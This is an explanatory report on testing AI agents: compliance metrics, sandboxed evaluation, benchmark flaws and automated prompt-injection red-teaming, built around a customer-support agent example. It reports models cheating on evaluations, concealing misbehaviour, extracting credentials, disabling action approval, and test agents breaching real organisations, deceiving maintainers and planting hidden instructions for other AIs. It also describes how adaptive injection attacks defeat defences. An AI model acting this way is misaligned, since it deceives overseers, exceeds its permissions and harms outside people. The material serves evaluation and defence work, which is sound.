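The approach comes from cloud security. Knoblauch and Großmann describe a pilot in which two cloud services exchanged sensitive data between banks and regulators, while software collected evidence on a subset of the applicable requirements. The certifying body issued a certificate for the pilot after a successful evaluation. The pilot showed that the approach was technically feasible, but the researchers acknowledged that it still needed human assessment and sacrificed some aspects of quality to allow automation. Their version for machine learning therefore starts with a manual setup phase, in which people choose requirements, measurements and limits, before an automated phase begins.

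Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025), in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems*, tried the method on a medical system that answers questions about radiology images. They applied part of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices from IG-NB, a German group of notified bodies. The method automates collecting evidence and comparing it with limits, so someone had to turn a question into measurable attributes before the trial could automate it. This may be difficult for much of the questionnaire. According to MDR Regulator's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices Questionnaire published by TEAM-NB*, the version issued jointly with the European association of notified bodies emphasises processes over product characteristics.

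The medical study's abstract describes the study as an illustration of how to evaluate conformity. It reports no verdict on the medical system and no comparison with a human audit, so it is weak evidence that the method produces the right verdict. The study was also not independent, because Fraunhofer FOKUS played a key role in writing the ETSI specification, according to the institute's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*.

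In *Towards Trustworthy AI Engineering*, Helmer, Martens and colleagues at another Fraunhofer institute translated the requirements of an AI audit catalogue into a healthcare IT provider's existing development process. They found that many tools for trustworthy AI already existed, but that nobody had integrated them into the engineering of development pipelines.

COMPL-AI (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) translated the AI Act's broad principles into technical requirements for large language models, matched these with existing benchmarks and tested 12 models. The results revealed shortcomings in the models' robustness, safety, diversity and fairness, and in the benchmarks themselves. A shared set of tests makes models comparable, which a provider's own metrics do not. But the mapping was the researchers' own interpretation of the law, and a good score did not create a presumption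 of conformity.

Later work has moved towards repeated checks on individual systems. ETSI's specification is one result, and *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2026) extends its method to the duties of general-purpose model providers. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) applies a similar idea to ISO/IEC 42001. It divides the standard into 159 audit questions and uses fixed rules to reach a verdict. Its software is deterministic only after the evidence has been coded, so interpreting a document still requires judgement.

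### Where operationalisation breaks down

Some requirements have no agreed metric. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. To measure how effectively its staff oversee the agent's replies, the support company could count how many replies reviewers open before approving them, but a reviewer can open a reply without reading it. The company could also insert faulty replies and count how many the reviewers reject. This count is closer to the purpose of oversight, but it would depend heavily on how obvious the faults were.

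Kuch and Kirmes, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, argue in *AI Certification* that the procedures for certifying AI are largely in place while the testing tools and metrics are still under development. *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026) similarly finds that researchers have catalogued many security metrics but paid little attention to deriving them systematically for certification. An auditor may therefore be able to follow a recognised certification procedure without having a recognised way to measure what the certificate covers.

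Thresholds often lack a stated reason. In the forecasting example, the team cites a common rule that an index between 0.1 and 0.25 means moderate drift and anything higher means major drift. It then sets the limit at 0.20 without explaining why 0.20 suits this retailer. The team could have justified the limit by linking the index to the cost of unsold stock. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* (Knoblauch, 2023) gives a 10% improvement in resilience against attacks as an example of a target. If attacks previously succeeded 80% of the time, a 10% relative reduction would still leave a success rate of 72%.

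Proxies can miss the harm even when the measurement is precise. Knoblauch and Großmann describe a business that needs accurate customer data and measures the share of records that are complete and correctly formatted, with a target of 95%. A wrong phone number with the right number of digits would count as accurate, so the business could reach 100% and still call the wrong people.

These problems are harder to correct when the provider chooses its own measures. The provider knows the system best, but it benefits from choosing a metric that the system can easily pass. Knoblauch and Großmann expected the auditee and the auditor to rely on expert knowledge, one to select the measures and the other to verify them. In a self-assessment, no second party verifies the choice. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, recommends mandatory third-party audits and periodic re-auditing to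 close gaps in the AI Act's oversight. Outside auditors would help most if they reviewed the metrics before the tests, when a bad choice is still easy to change.

The method's developers acknowledge that it still requires this judgement. In his 2023 presentation, Knoblauch listed among its limitations that operationalisation "can be subjective", that manual assessment remains necessary and that some aspects of quality cannot be measured. Automation makes the later steps repeatable, but it does not correct a poorly chosen metric.

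### The criterion for the support agent

The support company considers its requirement on personal data met if it can show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of attack attempts cause a disclosure.

An attack attempt is one run in which a tester tries to make the agent release another customer's data, for example by impersonating that customer or hiding instructions in a ticket. A disclosure occurs if the agent sends any of that data to someone not entitled to it, by email or through any other tool. Account numbers and descriptions that identify a person without naming them also count. The 95% confidence level requires enough attempts that a good result is unlikely to be due to chance, and fifty attempts without a disclosure would not be enough.

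The company counts attack attempts instead of all tickets because thousands of harmless tickets would dilute the rate. Many weak attacks would also dilute it, so the company must decide before testing which types of attack to use. It also needs a separate metric for ordinary tickets, because the agent can leak data without being attacked.

The company also has to justify the 1%. If it expects about 20 hostile tickets a month, similar to those in the test, a rate just under 1% would mean roughly one disclosure every five months. It might accept this if its other controls limited each disclosure to a single address, but a clinic using the same agent probably should not. Attackers can also try repeatedly. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of obtaining data at least once. The company would therefore also need to restrict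 repeated attempts, and whoever approves the threshold should record this condition next to it.

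## Evaluating an agent in a test environment

To check its 1% criterion, the support company has to give the agent hundreds of chances to disclose personal data without exposing any real customer's data. It therefore needs a test environment, where the agent has realistic tools and data but its actions affect nobody outside.

### The parts of an evaluation

The test runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the agent can run code, read files and call tools. The tools have to return realistic results. The company could install a copy of its ticketing software, fill the database with invented customers and connect the email tool to a server that stores messages without delivering them. If the email tool only returned errors, the agent could never leak anything by email, so a perfect score would not show whether it would leak data with a working tool.

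Each test case needs a task and a starting state. For example, the task could be a ticket in which Maria Evans asks what address the company has on file for her. The starting state could be a database with two customers of that name, only one of whom opened the ticket. The evaluator also limits the number of steps or the amount of computation. After each run, software saves the trajectory and restores the starting state so that any records the agent changed don't affect the next run.

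*Inspect*, an open-source framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), provides most of these parts. A dataset holds the test cases. A solver carries out the task and can be anything from a single model call to a full agent with tools. A scorer grades the result, and a log viewer shows what happened. *Inspect* supports several kinds of sandbox and can run external agents, such as the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, as well as its built-in ones. The support company could therefore test the agent it actually uses instead of a generic one with the same model.

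UK AISI wrote its own sandboxing plugins because the existing options were too restrictive. According to UK AISI, some could run Python code securely but prevented the agent from reaching the internet or a file system. Evaluators using Inspect still have to write the test cases and the scorer, so two companies could both use it on similar agents and produce results that nobody can compare.

Evaluators also need to read trajectories, because they can't tell from a score why an agent passed or failed. The support agent might pass a test only because a database query timed out before the agent could open the wrong record. Long runs are hard to read in full, and AISI has released two tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, to help evaluators find the parts that need a closer look.

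### Scoring by final state, forbidden action or judge

A final-state scorer compares the environment at the end of a run with the state it should be in. For Maria Evans's ticket, the mail server should hold one message to her, containing her own address. This method uses few resources and accepts any route to the right result. But a run would still pass if the agent opened the other woman's record before replying correctly.

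A scorer for forbidden actions would catch this, because it searches the trajectory for tool calls that the rules prohibit, such as a query for any customer except the verified one. However, it finds only the actions its author listed. If the list covers only queries for single records, the scorer might miss an export of the whole customer table.

Detecting some breaches requires understanding the text. A human reader or an LLM judge (a language model that decides whether a run passed) could recognise a disclosure such as "the other Ms Evans, who had the same operation". Judges make mistakes too, and their error rates affect how strong the results are as evidence.

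The support company would probably need all three methods. Invented data makes the first two easier, because each fictional customer can have a unique address, and a simple text search of the outgoing mail will then find every exact copy. The company also needs to score whether the agent answered the question, because an agent that never replies also leaks nothing.

### Success on one run and on every run

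Suppose that an agent succeeds on a task in a share *p* of its runs. Its chance of success on one run is *p*. Its chance of success on all of *k* runs, which researchers often write as pass^*k*, is

*p*<sup>*k*</sup>,

provided that the runs are independent and *p* stays the same. The two measures diverge quickly:

| Success on one run | Success on all of 10 runs | Success on all of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
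| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, an evaluator can estimate the chance that it would succeed in all of *k* runs as C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This is the chance that *k* runs picked at random from the *n* were all successful. With nine successes in ten runs and *k* = 5, the estimate is one half, because five runs picked at random include the failed run half the time.

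An average over many tasks can hide this difference. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of runs. The first has a 90% chance on every task, so it completes a given task eight times in a row only 43% of the time. The second always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, so it still completes 90% of the tasks eight times in a row. The company could send the second agent's problem tickets to staff, but it can't predict which of the first agent's replies will be wrong.

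Developers sometimes report the chance of at least one success in *k* runs, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *p* is the chance of success in a single run. This figure rises with every attempt, so an agent that succeeds half the time reaches 87.5% with three attempts. The measure is suitable when a programmer can look at three drafts and keep the one that works, but not when an agent sends emails, because the company cannot take back the bad ones.

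The formulas are also unreliable if runs influence each other. An agent that remembers earlier tickets could repeat one mistake for weeks. Testers who reset its memory before every run would see isolated errors and underestimate the problem.

### The effect of the harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another.

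Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so it can continue. The harness affected the score more than how much the model reasoned before each move. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter, well above its best result under the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

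OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the model's poor performance to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. With retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

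OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its own products. The company benefits from higher scores, but its argument is good if the purpose is to predict how a product will behave. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because a shared, minimal interface makes models from different providers comparable. It now reports and labels both results. Governance evidence about a particular agent should come from the harness the agent uses in operation, even if this makes its score harder to compare with those of other agents.

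Readers can easily lose track of which harness produced a figure. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the press compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage. The support company would make a similar error if it installed a new model and a new email filter, then credited the model for a drop in leaks.

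The computing budget also affects test results. UK AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing changed both agents' measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. In a safety test, a low cap could hide failures. For example, a run that ends after ten steps would miss a leak that would have happened at step twelve.

### How to count cheating

Evaluators also have to decide what to do when an agent reaches the goal in a way nobody intended. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about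 the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same set of runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

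Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not existed. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust.

AISI defines cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that every model in AISI's cybersecurity evaluations attempted to cheat, by this definition, at least some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. AISI's and METR's rates are not directly comparable because their definitions and tasks differ. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

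The support company could have the same problem if its scorer counted every closed ticket as resolved, because the agent could close tickets without answering them. The company should decide how to treat such runs before it sees the results, and report how many there were.

### Faults in the tests themselves

SWE-bench Verified was once a standard measure of how well AI systems write software. It contains 500 real faults from open-source projects. For each fault, the model receives the code and a description of the fault, and passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

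OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The company audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six experienced software engineers reviewing each one. The audit found material flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests rejected correct repairs that did not use a particular implementation. For example, one problem's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description did not mention. In another 18.8% of the audited problems, the tests checked for features that the description did not request.

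The 59.4% applies to problems that were difficult for o3, and the rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower. Still, about 82 of the 500 problems were defective. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

Some models solved problems that should have been almost impossible. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning the models had seen the problems or solutions during training. It used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three reproduced original repairs or exact details of some problem descriptions. A high score could therefore partly reflect memorization. The support company can avoid much of this problem by writing its own tickets and keeping them private.

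OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, while software engineers marked 249. Some tests were too strict, and others were so incomplete that a partial repair could pass. These two kinds of error can partly cancel out in the average score, so a plausible average does not show that the individual verdicts are right.

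OpenAI is judging benchmarks on which its own models compete, but others have also found problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. It uses only the 484 problems that it could validate on its own infrastructure.

Researchers have published checklists to catch such faults earlier. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. A task is valid if an agent can solve it only with the ability the test is meant to measure. An outcome is valid if the score correctly shows whether the agent solved the task. The reporting section covers what the benchmark's developers should disclose, including known flaws. Zhu and colleagues found that one customer-service benchmark counted empty responses as successes on some tasks.

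The support company could apply the same ideas before it tests the real agent. It could run a dummy agent that does nothing, which should fail every task that requires a reply. A second dummy, built to email a stranger's address, should trigger the disclosure scorer every time. A correct reply written by a staff member should pass. If any of these checks fails, the company needs to fix its tests before it draws conclusions about the agent.

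### Differences between the tested and the deployed agent

A sound test provides evidence about the configuration tested. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the model, the agent (the model in its harness) and the deployed system, which also includes other agents, human operators and their organisation. It reviews 240 documented testing practices and concludes that test results can satisfy a process requirement without justifying claims about the system in use. It locates the weakness in the argument from the results to those claims. The strength of that argument depends on how closely the tested version, conditions, inputs and measures match those in operation.

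Their subject is military, but the support company has the same problem. Its test might use an older system prompt, a small, tidy database, or simulated staff who read every reply before approving it. Any of these could make the agent look safer than it is in use.

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 differed from real use in the opposite direction, because AISI had switched off a safeguard, OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which detect and block dangerous activity. AISI examined how often the model carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes the targets as simulated maintainers of open-source projects. TNW separately reports a rate of 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6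 Sol.

The 29.2% rate was measured with the classifiers switched off, so it is not the rate at which the released product attacks anyone. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. The figure is still useful to customers because it suggests how much may depend on those protections. Only a further test with the classifiers switched on could measure how much they reduce the rate.

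The support company could test its agent with and without the email filter. If 6% of attack attempts cause a disclosure without the filter and 0.4% do with it, the company should compare the 0.4% with its 1% criterion. The 6% is a warning that the filter prevents most of the leaks, so a fault in the filter would quickly put the agent over the limit.

Another simulation that Socket describes ranked the same two models in the opposite order. It produced 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one of the flagged cases, Astra extracted a credential to read Slack messages, and in another it disabled the approval of individual actions. Socket accepts that Astra behaved better in those settings but not that it will reliably stay within its authorised scope everywhere. The disagreement between the two tests supports this caution. A customer who saw only one of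 them could misjudge which model is safer for its purpose.

Models may also recognise that they are in a test and behave differently from how they would in real use.

Evaluators can check for such differences by comparing test results with records of real use, if they can get them. METR had some of these records for GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI shared incidents from its internal use of the model. The incidents broadly matched METR's observations, since both included cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour. In some incidents, the model tried to instruct another instance to hide evidence. This makes METR's observations more credible, but it does not show how accurately the rate of such behaviour in a test predicts the rate in real use.

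METR also depended on OpenAI to provide the incidents, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve the published report. METR did not change its conclusions after the review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It adds that a future model with fewer visible problems could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection. Checking this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

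The support company can make a more direct comparison because it has its own live records. It could take last month's tickets, replace the personal data with invented data and run them through the test environment. If the agent opened a second customer's record in 5% of the live tickets but only 1% of the copies, the environment would be missing something that affects this behaviour. Richard and colleagues also recommend narrower claims with stated expiry conditions. The company could, for example, limit its claim to English-language enquiries about addresses and state that the claim expires when the model changes.

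### Agents under test that reached real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. According to Axios, Hugging Face analysed the attack with a Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.2, after running into the guardrails of American frontier models.

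Anthropic disclosed similar failures at the end of July. Anadolu Agency reported that three of the company's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

AISI then found a case in its own tests. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated corporate networks that agents try to break into. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and, as CyberScoop reported, created false identities to press its maintainers to approve the code. They also left hidden instructions where other AI systems might read and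 follow them. A second testing organisation disclosed further incidents on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

UK AISI had isolated the agents in its test from its other systems but deliberately given them internet access, because a human attacker would have it. The agents had not escaped from their sandbox. AISI had also switched off the developers' classifiers to measure the models' underlying ability. The task prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and several that they could not. But as OpenAI points out in its account, nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet.

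According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, misconfigured tasks led some agents to conclude wrongly that no permitted solution existed. AISI accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the agents' behaviour, but it had not expected anything of this kind or severity, including attempts to deceive real people. A clearer prompt might have prevented some of these actions, but it would still have been only an instruction, with the same weakness as the support company's system prompt.

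Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), published *Securing AI testing environments* in November 2026. The guidance covers cybersecurity tests in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests in which evaluators reduce or disable a model's safeguards. ASD warns testers not to rely only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. Testers should first work out how an agent could misuse each tool, permission and network connection. They should limit permissions and issue short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke. ASD also tells them to test the emergency shutdown and use lessons from incidents to improve later tests.

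Strict containment can make a test less realistic. If AISI had blocked the internet, it would have learned less about what a capable attacker could do with these models. Simulated targets are a compromise, and AISI used them in its September tests of Astra. But they take work to build, and an agent might behave differently towards a simulated maintainer than towards a real one.

The support company has an easier task, because its agent does not need the open internet to answer tickets. The company can block all outside connections, use credentials that do not work on the live database and keep the scorer where the agent cannot reach it. Before sending the first hostile ticket, it should also confirm that the test server holds back outgoing mail, because a test for leaks could otherwise email a real person.

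## Automated security testing of agents

A sandbox lets the support company send its agent hostile tickets without endangering real customers, but the company still has to decide what the tickets should say. In automated security testing, software writes the attacks, runs them and revises the ones that fail. The results depend heavily on which attacker the software imitates and how extensively it searches for successful attacks.

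### The threat model

A threat model sets out what a test assumes about what the attacker controls, what the attacker wants, and which tools and data the agent can reach. An attacker of the support agent controls a ticket's text, attachments and stated sender name, but not the system prompt or the database. The attacker wants another customer's personal data. The agent can search customer records and send email, so a single run could find the data and send it to the attacker.

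The threat model should also cover what the attacker knows. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition in which participants controlled a fixed part of one email, file or web page. Participants could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers would usually have to find this out, so the researchers treat the participants' success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not a forecast of real attacks. An attacker who can reply to the agent and try again might do better.

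*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much it helps an attacker to know the names of the user and the model. The standard attack on an agent running GPT-4o succeeded in 45.8% of cases. Using both correct names raised this only to 47.7%, but getting either name wrong cut it to about 23%. If the support company reused attacks written for another product without changing the names, its agent could look about twice as resistant as it is.

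### Prompt injection and the OWASP list

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it should process as one stream of text, with no reliable way to tell them apart. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and tells the agent to ignore its rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the command in material the agent reads, such as the ticket in the earlier example, an attachment or a help article, and the user may not know it is there.

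The harm comes from what the agent does next. In tool misuse, it uses a legitimate tool for a harmful purpose, such as emailing a customer list to an outsider. In privilege abuse, it uses access that the person making the request doesn't have. The support agent can read every customer's record, so a fraudster who cannot open the database might get the agent to retrieve records from it.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, includes all of these in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, names the ten risks, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises some of their definitions. The examples in the table apply the list to the support company.

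| OWASP risk | Possible case at the support company |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Text in a ticket makes the agent collect addresses instead of answering |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent emails a customer list to an outsider |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent opens a record that the sender has no right to see |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A search tool from a supplier contains malicious code |
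| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a script from an attachment |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | A false note in the agent's memory affects later tickets |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | The agent accepts a forged message from another agent |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One wrong customer match spreads to billing and delivery |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing draft persuades staff to approve a disclosure |
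| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent pursues a goal outside its assigned work |

The list helps identify overlooked risks, but it is not a test plan. The categories overlap, since one hostile ticket could hijack the agent's goal and make it misuse both the email tool and its access to records. Some risks also need a different kind of test. To find out whether staff approve a convincing but harmful draft, the company has to include them in the test.

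### How the automated loop works

The tester first chooses a goal that software can check, such as an email containing a particular fictional customer's address leaving the test server. An attacking model then writes an attack and places it in a ticket. The harness runs the agent on that ticket, and a scorer examines the tool calls and the outgoing mail. The attacking model receives the result and tries again with a revised attack until one succeeds or the budget runs out. The software stores each successful attack with its trajectory so staff can reproduce it and add it to a regression suite.

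Detailed feedback makes the loop more effective. For example, feedback showing that the agent opened the right record but did not send the email lets the attacking model keep the part of the attempt that worked, while a bare report of failure gives it little basis for improving the next attempt.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used three automated versions of this loop in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In search, a language model varies the most successful attempts so far. Reinforcement learning also updates the attacking model's parameters based on its scores. Gradient-based methods calculate which changes to the text would help the attack most, but they usually need access to the target model's internals, and the researchers still consider them unreliable for language models.

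An automated search for attacks that optimises for a score may also find attacks that the scorer wrongly counts as successful, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided LLM judges because an injection that takes over the agent could also take over the judge.

Even without manipulation, judges disagree about borderline cases. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applied two judging methods to the same 14,560 runs. The rates of full success were similar, at 5.6% and 5.3%, but the rates of partial compliance were 2.0% and 7.3%. The support company would need to decide beforehand how to count a run in which the agent opens a stranger's record but sends nothing. Under its criterion this is not a disclosure, but the company should record it separately as a warning.

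### Attack success and task success

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Task success under attack, which Debenedetti and colleagues call utility under attack, is the share in which the agent completed the user's legitimate task correctly and without harmful side effects:

attack success rate = attempts that achieved the attacker's goal / all attack attempts

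task success under attack = attempts with the user's task done correctly and no harmful side effect / all attack attempts

Suppose the company tests two agents on the same 1,000 tickets, each containing a legitimate question and an attack. The first agent makes 5 disclosures and answers 900 tickets correctly, so its attack success rate is 0.5% and its task success is 90%. The second refuses anything unusual, discloses nothing and answers 300 tickets correctly. Its attack success rate is 0%, but staff would have to deal with the other 700 tickets. If the company reported only the attack success rate, the second agent would look better and readers would not see how much work it left for staff. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, found that attacks reduced task success across model families, so an attack can disrupt the agent's work even when it fails to achieve the attacker's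 goal.

A low attack success rate can also reflect an agent's lack of ability. In the original AgentDojo tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the malicious task even after accepting it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a check in AgentDojo that gives the agent the malicious task as an ordinary user request. If the agent fails even then, its failure under attack is not evidence of resistance.

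Readers also need to know what counts as an attempt. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants made 271,588 distinct attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. The researchers used all attempts as the denominator, which gives a success rate of 3.2%. Counting only submissions would give 12.8%.

### From fixed attacks to adaptive attacks

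A fixed attack set uses the same attacks on every agent, which makes tests easy to repeat and agents easy to compare, but developers can train a model or adjust a filter to stop those particular attacks. An adaptive attack changes in response to the target and its defences, as a determined attacker would.

AgentDojo supports both. Its first version had 97 user tasks in simulated workspace, Slack, travel and banking environments. Debenedetti and colleagues combined these with malicious tasks to create 629 security cases, which they scored by checking the final state of the environment. The results varied widely between cases. Attacks on the GPT-4o agent succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack environment, whereas one malicious travel task, which required booking an expensive hotel and emailing out personal data, never succeeded.

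The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used AgentDojo in January 2025 to test an agent running an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's workspace environment. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time on held-out tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker might not need to know much about the particular system.

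CAISI also repeated attacks on five malicious tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt at each task to 80% after 25. The tasks ranged in severity from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files. CAISI recommends examining each task separately because an average can hide a rare but very damaging success.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The table compares some of these results with those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

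| Model or defence | Fixed or earlier attacks | New or adaptive attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% | CAISI |
| Spotlighting, which marks trusted text with special delimiters | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |

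Filters that detect injections did little better. The search attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters and 71% of the time against the other. It also succeeded against MELON, a defence that depends on a hidden second run of the model, 76% of the time without knowledge of how MELON works and 95% with it. The support company should therefore give its testers a full description of its email filter, because the filter may fail once an attacker learns how it works.

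These results make a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks very weak evidence that a system can resist a skilled attacker. However, the experiments used generous computing budgets and don't show that every real attacker would succeed. The researchers also warn that the rates are not comparable across defences because the benchmarks differed. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

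### Public attack competitions

Competitions add human attackers, who can try approaches that no existing program uses. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran the largest such competition up to that time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents running 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts caused an agent to violate its policy, and participants succeeded repeatedly against every model.

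Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. For breaches of confidentiality, the support company's main concern, the rates were 29.8% and 7.8%. A company that tests only what users type into the chat window could therefore miss the type of attack that succeeds more often.

The organisers also selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. A single attempt produced violations in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts produced violations in close to 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the competition. The rates are higher than for random attempts because these attacks had already succeeded, but a real attacker could also reuse attacks that had worked elsewhere.

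The later competition analysed by Dziemian and colleagues had 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and computer use. Most attacks counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and did not reveal it in its final reply. For example, the support company's agent could email another person's address to an outsider, then send the customer a polite answer that didn't mention it.

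Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Staff of several developers whose models were in the competition co-wrote the paper, but the organisers hid the models' names from participants to reduce bias. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. This suggests that testers could develop attacks on a robust model and reuse them on others, though they would still need attacks specific to their own agent.

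### Results for models released in 2026

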